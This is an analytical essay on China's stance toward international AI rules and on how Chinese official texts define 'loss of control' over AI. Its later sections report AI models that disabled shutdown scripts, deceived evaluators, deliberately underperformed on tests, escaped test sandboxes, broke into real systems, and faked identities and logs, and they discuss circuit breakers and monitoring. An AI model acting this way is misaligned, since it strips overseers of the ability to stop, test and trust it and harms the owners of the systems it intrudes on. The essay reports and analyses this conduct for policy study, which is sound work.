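# China's position on binding international AI rules and the loss of human control over AI, compared with Western approaches

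## Who speaks for China on AI, and what has happened since 2023

Since 2023 China's government has called for common international rules on artificial intelligence (AI), and its leaders have begun to warn publicly that people could lose control of AI systems. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Chinese state and the Communist Party, raised both subjects in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" and for measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). Loss of control roughly means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

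China could be asking for a treaty that it would itself have to obey, shared technical standards, or a bigger say for developing countries in a field that American companies dominate. Xi's speech contains some support for each reading. He spoke of aligning "governance rules and technical standards", promised developing countries 5,000 training places and welcomed a new international organisation in Shanghai, but he did not mention a treaty.

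China's position on AI is hard to identify partly because many people and publications get quoted as "China". Since 2023, China's president, a spy chief, a Party journal and a professor have all warned about AI, but only some of them can commit the Chinese state to anything.

### Which statements carry authority

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, judged how authoritative a Chinese statement was by its issuer's place in the hierarchy. The China Project's guide *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) uses her rule to sort sources into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative. 88 Bar's *Decoding the ‘voice of China’ through media reports* cautions that Miller and her colleague Michael Swaine devised these categories for foreign-policy commentary about the United States. The categories therefore need some adjustment for AI, where regulators and technical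 committees also matter.

Xi is China's most authoritative voice on AI. As the Party's General Secretary, he has the final say in every policy area, according to a China Focus study of foreign-policy statements. That is one reason his Shanghai speech drew so much attention. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi made his most substantial earlier remarks on AI in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and that outsiders saw only summaries. The Shanghai speech was available to them in full, and it included his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

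Premier Li Qiang, who heads the State Council (China's cabinet), and the vice premiers come next after Xi. They rarely depart from Xi's line, but they often state it earlier or more vividly. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, collects several examples. In July 2025, Li asked for a global framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible", and Xi asked for nearly the same thing a year later. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large, obvious threat that everyone ignores. He wanted "robust rules", worked out under the United Nations.

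Laws and State Council documents have a different kind of authority from speeches, which give officials a direction but don't impose duties on companies as laws do. China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into one, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). For now, China relies on narrower regulations, such as the rules on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025.

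Ministries also make official statements, but each speaks from its own area of responsibility. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chen also named two American models as dangers to Chinese infrastructure. Such warnings are to be expected from the head of an intelligence service, and the essay should not be read as China's negotiating position.

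Frameworks from standards bodies rank a step lower. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, issued with China's computer emergency response centre in 2024 and revised in 2025. The framework is guidance without legal force, but it is a better source of technical detail than any speech, and TC260 worked under the cyberspace regulator's direction. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls version 2.0 the closest thing China has to an official classification of risks from the most capable models.

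*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") may well outrank a ministry on doctrine, but it ranks lower on what China would sign, because a journal neither negotiates nor regulates. State Media Monitor's *Qiushi* (2026) describes the journal as the organ of the Party's Central Committee, which owns it and uses it to set out doctrine, and reports that its articles go through five reviews. *Original Source*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, rates it a highly authoritative guide to the Party's ideology.

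A piece's authority also depends on its byline. Xi's own texts, which appear regularly in *Qiushi*, carry his authority wherever they are published. Some pen names in the Party press stand for institutions. The Diplomat's *Pseudonyms with Chinese Characteristics* (2017) gives the example of "Guo Ping", which represents the cyberspace regulator. Analysts disagree about how much weight pen-name pieces deserve. Swaine first treated the pen-name commentaries on foreign affairs in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, as quasi-authoritative, but later ranked them as the highest of the non-authoritative sources.

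In November 2026, *Qiushi* printed an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) said that AI might come to threaten human survival. The journal gave no affiliation for Qing Yuan. The LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

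Qing Yuan treats Xi's speech as a guide and repeats his demand that AI always remain under human control. The speech has no equivalent of the essay's sentence about human survival. It is safest to attribute the demand for control to China's leadership, and the warning about survival to a Party journal whose editors allowed it.

State media differ in how reliably they indicate official positions. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes the official texts of speeches and documents, and *People's Daily* editorials express the Central Committee's views. *Global Times* belongs to *People's Daily* but is a commercial paper, and Miller considers nothing in it authoritative in any meaningful sense. Foreign reporters still quote it constantly because it responds quickly and harshly. In September 2026, it criticized calls by the American developer Anthropic to slow AI development, calling them a "Cold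 War" tactic. The criticism was evidence of what censors would tolerate, but revealed little about what diplomats would accept.

Scholars have the least authority, though some have influence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Neither can bind the government. MIRI's memo lists their remarks alongside those of Xi and Li as signs of Chinese willingness to cooperate. Taken at face value, the list overstates what Beijing has endorsed.

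### Which agency does what

The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks and published its first general proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in 2023. Asia Society finds that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the domestic agencies that manage AI, and that it relies on outside experts such as Xue's institute at Tsinghua. It would therefore need others to carry out any commitment it negotiated.

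The most important of those is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online content, data security and algorithms. Companies must register generative AI services with it, and developers of large language models must submit security assessments. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, so the same office handles AI safety and political censorship. It also has close access to the top leadership, because Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, holds a position on the Party commission above it.

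The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers investment and infrastructure, including data centres. It has been gaining influence over AI but has no particular expertise in model safety. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and one of its vice ministers has represented China at international AI safety meetings, including the one in Paris in 2025. The police, the state security ministry and the armed forces also have a stake, mostly out of public view.

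These bodies' roles overlap. In July 2026 the cyberspace regulator published its own initiative on the global governance of AI agents, and the planning agency published its own plan for international AI cooperation, so the foreign ministry is no longer the only body shaping foreign policy on AI. No Chinese body yet combines expertise in testing the most capable models with the power to act on the results. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which some writers call China's AI safety institute, is a network of existing institutions, several of which test models, though the network itself does not. Asia Society finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington.

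### Some technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Until recently, American companies built nearly all of them. But when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth among 189 models, according to the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026) in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*.

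An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. It might book a trip or rewrite software rather than just answer a question as a chatbot does.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can recall them once they are released. Kimi K3 is open-weight, as are the leading models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, two other Chinese developers.

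Computing power is the capacity of specialised chips to do the enormous number of calculations needed to train and run AI. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips. Electricity is also a limit, and Zhou reports a common industry view that it now holds back expansion more than chip supply does.

### What "Western" means here

"Western" here refers to the United States, the European Union and Britain. The label is loose, as it is in Chinese writing. For example, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report and a good example of Chinese scholarly writing, argues that Western countries as a group have moved from preventing risks towards competing for technological advantage.

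Washington and London have both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, but the US, Britain and the EU started with different policies and still disagree. The EU's AI Act is a general law that places legal duties on companies according to risk. Donald Trump, after returning to office in 2025, revoked his predecessor's main order on AI and set out to remove regulation. Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety in 2023 and keeps a state institute that tests models, including Chinese ones. Where their policies differ, it makes more sense to name the government than to speak of "the West".

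### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2026

- October 2023: China publishes the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- November 2023: China and the United States both sign the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus.
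- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: TC260 issues the first AI Safety Governance Framework.
- November 2024: Xi and President Joe Biden affirm in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: Ding Xuexiang calls for "robust rules" on AI at Davos.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions present the China AI Safety and Development Association around the Paris AI Action Summit.
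- July 2025: The White House releases *America's AI Action Plan*.
- 26 July 2025: China releases the text that Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces, and Li Qiang proposes a new international AI body.
- 15 September 2025: TC260 issues version 2.0 of its framework.
- September 2025: The United Nations launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
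- November 2025: Xi promotes the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to Asia-Pacific leaders.
- May 2026: The cyberspace regulator and other agencies issue guidelines on AI agents.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and China announces a new government dialogue on AI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order creating voluntary, classified evaluations of frontier models.
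- July 2026: The UN's Global Dialogue holds its first meeting, in Geneva.
- July 2026: Founding members sign the agreement that creates WAICO, with its seat in Shanghai.
- 17 July 2026: Xi addresses the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.
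- 16 November 2026: *Qiushi* publishes Qing Yuan's essay.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet for an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year by the count of Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

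## What "loss of control" means in Chinese official texts

Chinese officials use two terms when discussing control over AI. The older one in AI policy, *kěkòng* (可控), means "controllable" and appears in stock phrases such as "secure and controllable". The newer one, *shīkòng* (失控), means "out of control" or "loss of control". A promise to keep AI controllable does not necessarily refer to machines that resist their operators.

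Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "controllable" may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An official could therefore call a model uncontrollable even if it does not act on its own, because it discusses forbidden subjects, because hackers can take it over, or because a foreign supplier can cut off the chips it runs on.

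*Shīkòng* is narrower, though it too has several uses. In one passage of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), "loss of control" means only a breakdown that misuse or an outside attack can cause in a self-driving car or a diagnostic system. Version 2.0 also refers to losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the worry is that terrorists could get hold of this knowledge. Foreign readers have mostly been interested in loss of control in the sense of AI systems escaping human direction.

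### The framework's first two versions

That last meaning developed mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 first issued this non-binding guidance in September 2024 and has revised it each September since.

In Version 1.0, published on 9 September 2024, TC260 divided risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as biased training data or fabricated output, and application risks come from how people use it. Loss of control was last in the application class, listed under "ethical risks" after discrimination and disruption of the social order. TC260 wrote only one sentence about it, saying that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans".

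The official English text states that there is such a risk, while The Straits Times translates the Chinese more weakly, as a possibility that "could not be ruled out". The sentence also combines behavior that people could test for with awareness, which they can't currently test for. An engineer could check whether a program had copied itself to another server, but the program could do that without being aware of anything.

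Version 1.0's remedy for uncontrollable AI did not fit the problem very well. In a table at the end of the document that pairs each risk with a countermeasure, TC260 prescribed emergency management and control measures for AI used in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Those would help when a hospital's system fails, but it's hard to see what they would do about a model that is already copying itself elsewhere. Some of the general recommendations seem more useful, such as registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, holding emergency drills, and making sure users in key sectors can quickly switch back to human methods.

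Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. China's computer emergency response centre organised the drafting, and the official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the result a "technical document" of the standards committee. This status is modest, but the document has practical effects. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 took only four months after version 1.0 to draft a plan for the technical standards that would implement it. Ten days after version 2.0 was released, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

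The new version had a third class of risks, 衍生, which covers what AI does to society as its use spreads, such as lost jobs or students who stop thinking for themselves. English translations call these risks either "derivative" or "secondary", and TC260's own English contents page for version 3.0 uses both. Xi later used the Chinese term. The text of version 1.0 has only two classes, although Geopolitechs says it already had the third.

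TC260 also rewrote the loss-of-control scenario so that it began with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which the AI would gather resources, replicate and seek power, according to The Straits Times. "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" became one of the framework's governing principles. An expert interpretation on the cyberspace regulator's website connected this principle to threats to human survival and mentioned AI "breaking loose". In a commentary on the same website, quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The regulator published these explanations, but they are Chinese specialists' interpretations of the principle and go further than its wording.

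The countermeasures now matched the danger more closely. Sheehan and Singer describe "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, along with a requirement that people make the final decision at critical stages. As long as the system does not interfere with these controls, a circuit breaker would halt it automatically when its behaviour crosses some limit, and one-click control would let a person halt it by hand.

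Loss of control was still not a top priority. It is one of nearly thirty risks covered in Version 2.0. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Testers had started to take the subject more seriously by February 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark that month.

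### Xi's speech and the party-journal essay

Xi spoke about both controllable AI and loss of control in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he first asked that AI be "secure and controllable" and called it a "trusted tool for humanity". He wanted governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to use laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he called for measures to forestall loss of control.

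He gave no definition or example. The measures he listed are much like those a government takes against floods or epidemics: making rules, watching for trouble, warning people and sending help. These measures work when there is time to act on a warning, but they would work less well against the sudden leap in intelligence that TC260 had described ten months earlier, which might follow soon after any warning.

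In the same passage, Xi objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. This complaint is about other governments, not the behaviour of machines, so the passage uses "security" in more than one sense.

The passage is the first known use of "loss of control" about AI, though Xi had raised the danger in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. The most careful reading of the passage is in DigiChina's forum, where Arcesati says the term most likely means AI systems running amok. She doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment as international safety researchers use the word, meaning the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. Misalignment would be a cause of loss of control that lies inside the model.

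Arcesati sees one hint that Xi may have had this in mind in the word "inherent", which could refer to flaws in how models are designed. The hint is weak on its own, because TC260's class of inherent risks also includes badly labelled training data and interrupted chip supplies. Xi could have meant almost anything that can go wrong before a product reaches its users.

In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focuses more on where the passage came in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly in a list. Xi gave it a prominent place, and a few days earlier he had discussed AI safety at some length at a national science conference. Lu links the change to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged, Chinese decision-makers thought that regulating applications was enough and that the safety of the underlying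 models could wait.

The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay with a different idea of control. According to Arcesati, the essay leaned towards a broad definition of human control that includes preserving human judgment, power and "subjectivity" (roughly, people's standing as the ones who act). On this view, people could lose control even if AI systems followed instructions. Systems that did so reliably might even make this more likely, since people would have less reason to check the output.

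Arcesati contrasts this with Western debates, which focus on existential risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The contrast was less clear by November, when the same journal printed an essay in which, according to jacquesthibs's summary, Qing Yuan warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations. The Party's theorists have evidently not settled on one meaning of "loss of control".

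### Version 3.0 and the turn to agents

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, two months after Xi's speech. The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the cyberspace regulator's own data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In an interview carried in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told Chinese state television that the framework would serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products, though it was not mandatory.

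The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of the technology will outrun human foresight and control. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, had already warned that July about loss of control from recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. This concern doesn't depend on AI being self-aware, because a system without awareness could still speed up the process by helping to build a better one.

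The principle on preventing loss of control now repeats Xi's list almost word for word: laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, to keep AI always under human control. Before the list, TC260 added "loss of control of agent behaviour" (智能体行为失控) as a prominent risk to prevent, which Xi had not mentioned. The phrase "preventing loss of control" thus appeared in the technical document in 2025, then in Xi's 2026 speech, and then in the technical document again. TC260's new wording is probably the best available guide to what Chinese officials took Xi to mean.

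Version 3.0 still classes AI's possible escape from human control as a derivative risk, a danger to society at large. But it also covers the subject under the inherent risks of models, where it lists, alongside hallucination, behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 writes that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

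A box beside the entry describes cases from industry reports, without naming a company or a model. Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to continue the task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. In other cases, a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment and intruded into real systems. According to the box, such conduct makes it harder to operate models safely, to interrupt them and to trust the results of safety tests.

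Western alignment researchers study these same behaviours. TC260's list of model risks also includes insufficient safety alignment in training, which it says can leave a model without properly internalised safety rules. Version 1.0 had mentioned alignment mainly in connection with "value and ethical risks". The doubt Arcesati expressed in July still seems fair about what China's leaders have said in public, but it no longer applies to the regulator's technical committee.

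One remaining difference is that the model in this entry breaks rules to finish a task and needs no ambitions of its own. Version 3.0 similarly describes cyberattacks in which an agent with a legitimate goal forms the intention to attack and carries out the attack by itself. These accounts make loss of control look more like an engineering fault than a struggle for power, and a technical standards committee can do more about engineering faults.

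Its remedies are mostly forms of testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, with the tests changing as the technology changes. Wang Zhiwei of the cyberspace regulator's data and technology centre says in the same article that regular professional tests of safety guardrails and checks for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components still have to be put in place.

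Another difficulty, shown in a box in the framework, is that a model that hides its abilities during tests can pass all three kinds of check. TC260 added an appendix on managing the risks of agents and recommended regulatory sandboxes, where developers try out new products under supervision. It also grades risks by what a system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, so that stricter measures apply to more dangerous systems.

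Chinese regulation already covered agents by then. The guidelines that the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" among security risks such as data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, The Straits Times reports. They tell developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Much of the related technical work is just as practical. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a report on agent standards that mainly concerns leaked data, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy.

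### How international bodies define it

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, is the closest thing to an agreed international account of "loss of control". China is among the more than thirty countries and organisations that nominated members of its advisory panel, though the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy. The latest edition, from February 2026, applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it, so a system that misbehaves only until engineers shut it down would not qualify (Bengio, 2026).

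Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, reviewed existing definitions in AI and in older fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It proposed a scale from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The scale helps compare Chinese and foreign texts, because much of what TC260 now calls loss of control is nearer to "deviation", while the future described in version 1.0 is "strict" loss of control.

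The United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI discussed loss of control in its first thematic brief, on 21 September 2026, using a real incident. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity exercise got around their restrictions and broke into another company's systems. According to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a Chinese broadcaster's account of the brief, the agents broke out of isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating. The headline describes this as AI "crossing the line" (越界), a milder and perhaps more exact term than "loss of control".

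### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to particular cases to make them easier to compare. It uses "controllable" in the broad sense that Arcesati describes, and its third column follows TC260's framework unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Is AI still "controllable" (可控)? | Is it "loss of control" (失控)? | Is it loss of control in the International AI Safety Report's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
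| A chatbot produces banned political content | No: political control has failed | No | No |
| An agent leaves its test environment | No: cybersecurity has failed | Yes | Only if nobody can readily regain control |
| A country depends on foreign chips | No: self-reliance is lacking | No | No |
| People gradually cede decisions to machines | Debatable | Only in the party journal's wider sense | Yes, in a passive form |

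The chatbot in the first case breaks the state's rules, but it hasn't escaped human control and may be doing just what its user wants. In version 1.0, TC260 put such output under "information and content safety" and described it as a threat to "ideological security", in a separate place from the sentence about AI seizing control. Sheehan and Singer find, though, that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. They add that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, so a Party official has reason to fear both problems and may see little need to separate them.

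Chinese and foreign concerns match most closely on agents that leave their test environment. Version 3.0 describes almost this exact event, and the UN panel devoted its first brief to one. Chinese and American models have both done it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British government testing sandbox in August 2026, The Straits Times reports, and OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The disagreement is about how serious an event must be before it counts as loss of control. Hugging Face analysed the intrusion afterwards with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, so people had not lost control for good. The intrusion was therefore a warning of loss of control by the international report's standard, but already an instance of it by TC260's. Negotiators could avoid this argument by writing a rule that names the conduct, such as leaving a test environment or disabling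 a shutdown script.

Dependence on foreign chips is the clearest example of why "controllable" is a risky word to translate. TC260 lists it as an inherent risk and accuses "certain countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. A Chinese-made chip would solve that problem but would not make the model running on it easier to stop. When a Chinese official calls for controllable AI, a foreign counterpart therefore has to ask whether the official means the model's behaviour or the origin of its hardware.

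The Chinese texts differ most on the last case, in which people slowly hand over decisions. TC260 has addressed it since version 1.0, which advised users in key sectors to avoid relying completely on AI and to keep records of when people overrule it. In version 2.0, TC260 expressed concern that dependence on AI could erode people's ability to learn and do research independently. The May 2026 guidelines leave the final decision over an agent's actions to its user. These documents treat the danger as over-reliance, while the July essay treats it as part of the question of human control.

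International experts have had the same difficulty. The first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, distinguished active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. The two need different remedies. A circuit breaker can stop an agent that is attacking a server, but it won't trip when a ministry's staff approve everything an AI system recommends. The only safeguard there is staff who can still do the work themselves and sometimes reject the system's advice.

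## The argument that weak global rules make loss of control more likely

Chinese officials link weak international rules to the danger of losing control of AI, but none has made the full argument in one place. Parts of it appear in two speeches, a press briefing and the *Qiushi* essay. Some of the speakers also complain about weak rules for reasons that have little to do with loss of control.

### Four statements, January 2025 to November 2026

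Ding Xuexiang made the competition part of the argument at Davos on 21 January 2025. According to the official summary in *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), he compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver won't feel safe pressing the accelerator without working brakes. He said China would not "engage in excessive international competition", but that disorderly competition among countries would become the "gray rhino". He wanted "strong and effective rules" that all countries had helped to write, and he cited the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity as a precedent. He warned of a "Pandora's box", which could mean almost any risk, but did not say that AI might act on its own.

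In Shanghai that July, Li Qiang added the complaint that "global AI governance remains fragmented," citing differences between countries' regulatory philosophies and institutions (Voice of Nigeria, *China’s Premier Calls for Global AI Cooperation Framework*, 2025). Reuters (2025) reported the same complaint. The official summary that Geopolitechs (2025) translated does not include the word "fragmented." In it, Li asks for a widely accepted framework and says that humanity should control AI however it evolves.

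Li worried mainly that fragmentation would limit access to AI. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports his warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A country can be shut out of AI without anyone losing control of it, so the speech supports only part of the argument. The body he proposed that day, which became WAICO, was partly meant to address exclusion.

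China's foreign ministry linked rules more closely to loss of control on 15 September 2026, when a reporter asked its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about American executives' calls to slow AI down and the risk of AI-designed biological weapons. Guo did not estimate that risk, but he said that rapid development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He added that no single country or company could develop effective solutions on its own.

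That last remark is worded slightly differently in Xinhua's Chinese report, where Guo says it is hard to reach effective solutions by relying only on 个别国家 ("certain countries") or on companies. Two months later in *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan used the same phrase for unnamed countries that impose export controls. Guo probably meant both that countries depend on each other and that America and its companies should not settle the matter by themselves.

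Qing Yuan came closest to making the whole argument. The essay claims that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, then warns that AI could threaten human survival. These points end a paragraph on cross-border dangers that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then argues that international governance is slow, fragmented, poorly enforced and damaged by geopolitical rivalry, so governments usually start responding to a risk only after it has spread widely.

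Together, these statements give an argument with five premises:

1. AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them (Qing Yuan, and more mildly Guo).
2. Competition leads developers and states to cut back on safety (Ding, by implication).
3. A failure in one country can harm others (Qing Yuan).
4. Present international rules are too weak or too fragmented to prevent this (Li and Qing Yuan).
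5. Common rules would change what developers and states do (Ding, by analogy with nuclear safety and biosecurity).

### What the *Qiushi* essay proposes

Qing Yuan's remedies are much milder than the warning. Countries would quickly develop and openly share better tools for spotting risks, tracing software flaws and detecting faked media. Each state would choose the regulatory model that suits it instead of having a single template imposed. Industry would have reasonable room to experiment within red lines, which Qing Yuan doesn't specify. Qing Yuan also proposes computing power and training for developing countries, and an effort to make national rules compatible.

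The last proposal is that governments should start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, because full agreement is out of reach for now. They should build trust through practical projects and address autonomous weapons, data protection and the governance of algorithms through long-term dialogue. Neither list includes models that break free of human constraints, unless "governance of algorithms" is meant to cover them.

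Qing Yuan complains that negotiating a single technical standard can take years while the technology changes daily, but recommends an approach that could also take years to reach the most dangerous systems. A joint flood-warning project might help officials trust one another, but neither government would learn from it what the other's AI laboratories are doing.

Qing Yuan does not ask for a slowdown either. To address technology outrunning governance, the essay proposes speeding up governance so that innovation and risk control advance together. Zhong Yan (2026) had been more explicit in July, writing in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, that the answer to the risks was certainly not to refuse to develop and use AI.

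The essay does not mention a slowdown, but that does not necessarily amount to a refusal. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation", the training of one model on another's output. Chinese officials and state media dismissed Amodei's essay, but Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, find that they mostly attacked what he said about China and barely discussed pacing. Sheehan and Zhuang also found scepticism in the wider Chinese technology and policy community about his motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible. Some influential policy specialists told them that they were interested in pacing as one possible response to growing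 risks.

Sheehan was struck by how strong the *Qiushi* essay's language was. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers took the crucial term 智能爆发 to mean an "intelligence burst" rather than an "intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion usually means accelerating self-improvement, whereas a burst could be any rapid growth in ability. The looser reading makes the process less dramatic but doesn't change the essay's warning about AI's goals and human survival.

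On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished the warning word for word in an extract from the essay. A second extract, posted the same day, repeated the proposals without strengthening them. The warning was probably not a slip, because editors who regretted it would be unlikely to have reprinted it.

### Whether capability is outrunning control

The best Chinese evidence comes from *AI越界警示* (2026), an article in a Xinhua newspaper by Hu Naying, a safety specialist at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Hu reports that some models under test fetched the answers from outside instead of solving the problem. Others concluded that their target might be a real system, but reasoned that it was part of the test and continued. One created false identities to get malicious code into a real open-source project, then altered its activity records when people challenged it.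 In its own tests, the academy found that some frontier models would exceed their authority and attack real systems under certain conditions.

Hu blames two fairly mundane mistakes by developers. They reward a model for finishing tasks without sufficiently restricting how it does so, which teaches it to exploit loopholes. They also rely on written instructions where they need physical or technical barriers, for example by telling a model not to go online instead of cutting its network connection.

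American developers say much the same about their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor and align such advanced systems, according to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026).

Hu also makes the best case for caution about this evidence, pointing out that the incidents do not show that AI is generally out of control and that in some tests the evaluators had switched off protections that public products have. Zhong Yan quotes a more fundamental objection from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

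The second objection matters less than it seems, because a model can attack a server without having human motives. Hu answers the first by arguing that safeguards already visibly lag behind capabilities and that governments should act before failures become widespread. I find this persuasive if the premise is only that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within the limits set for them.

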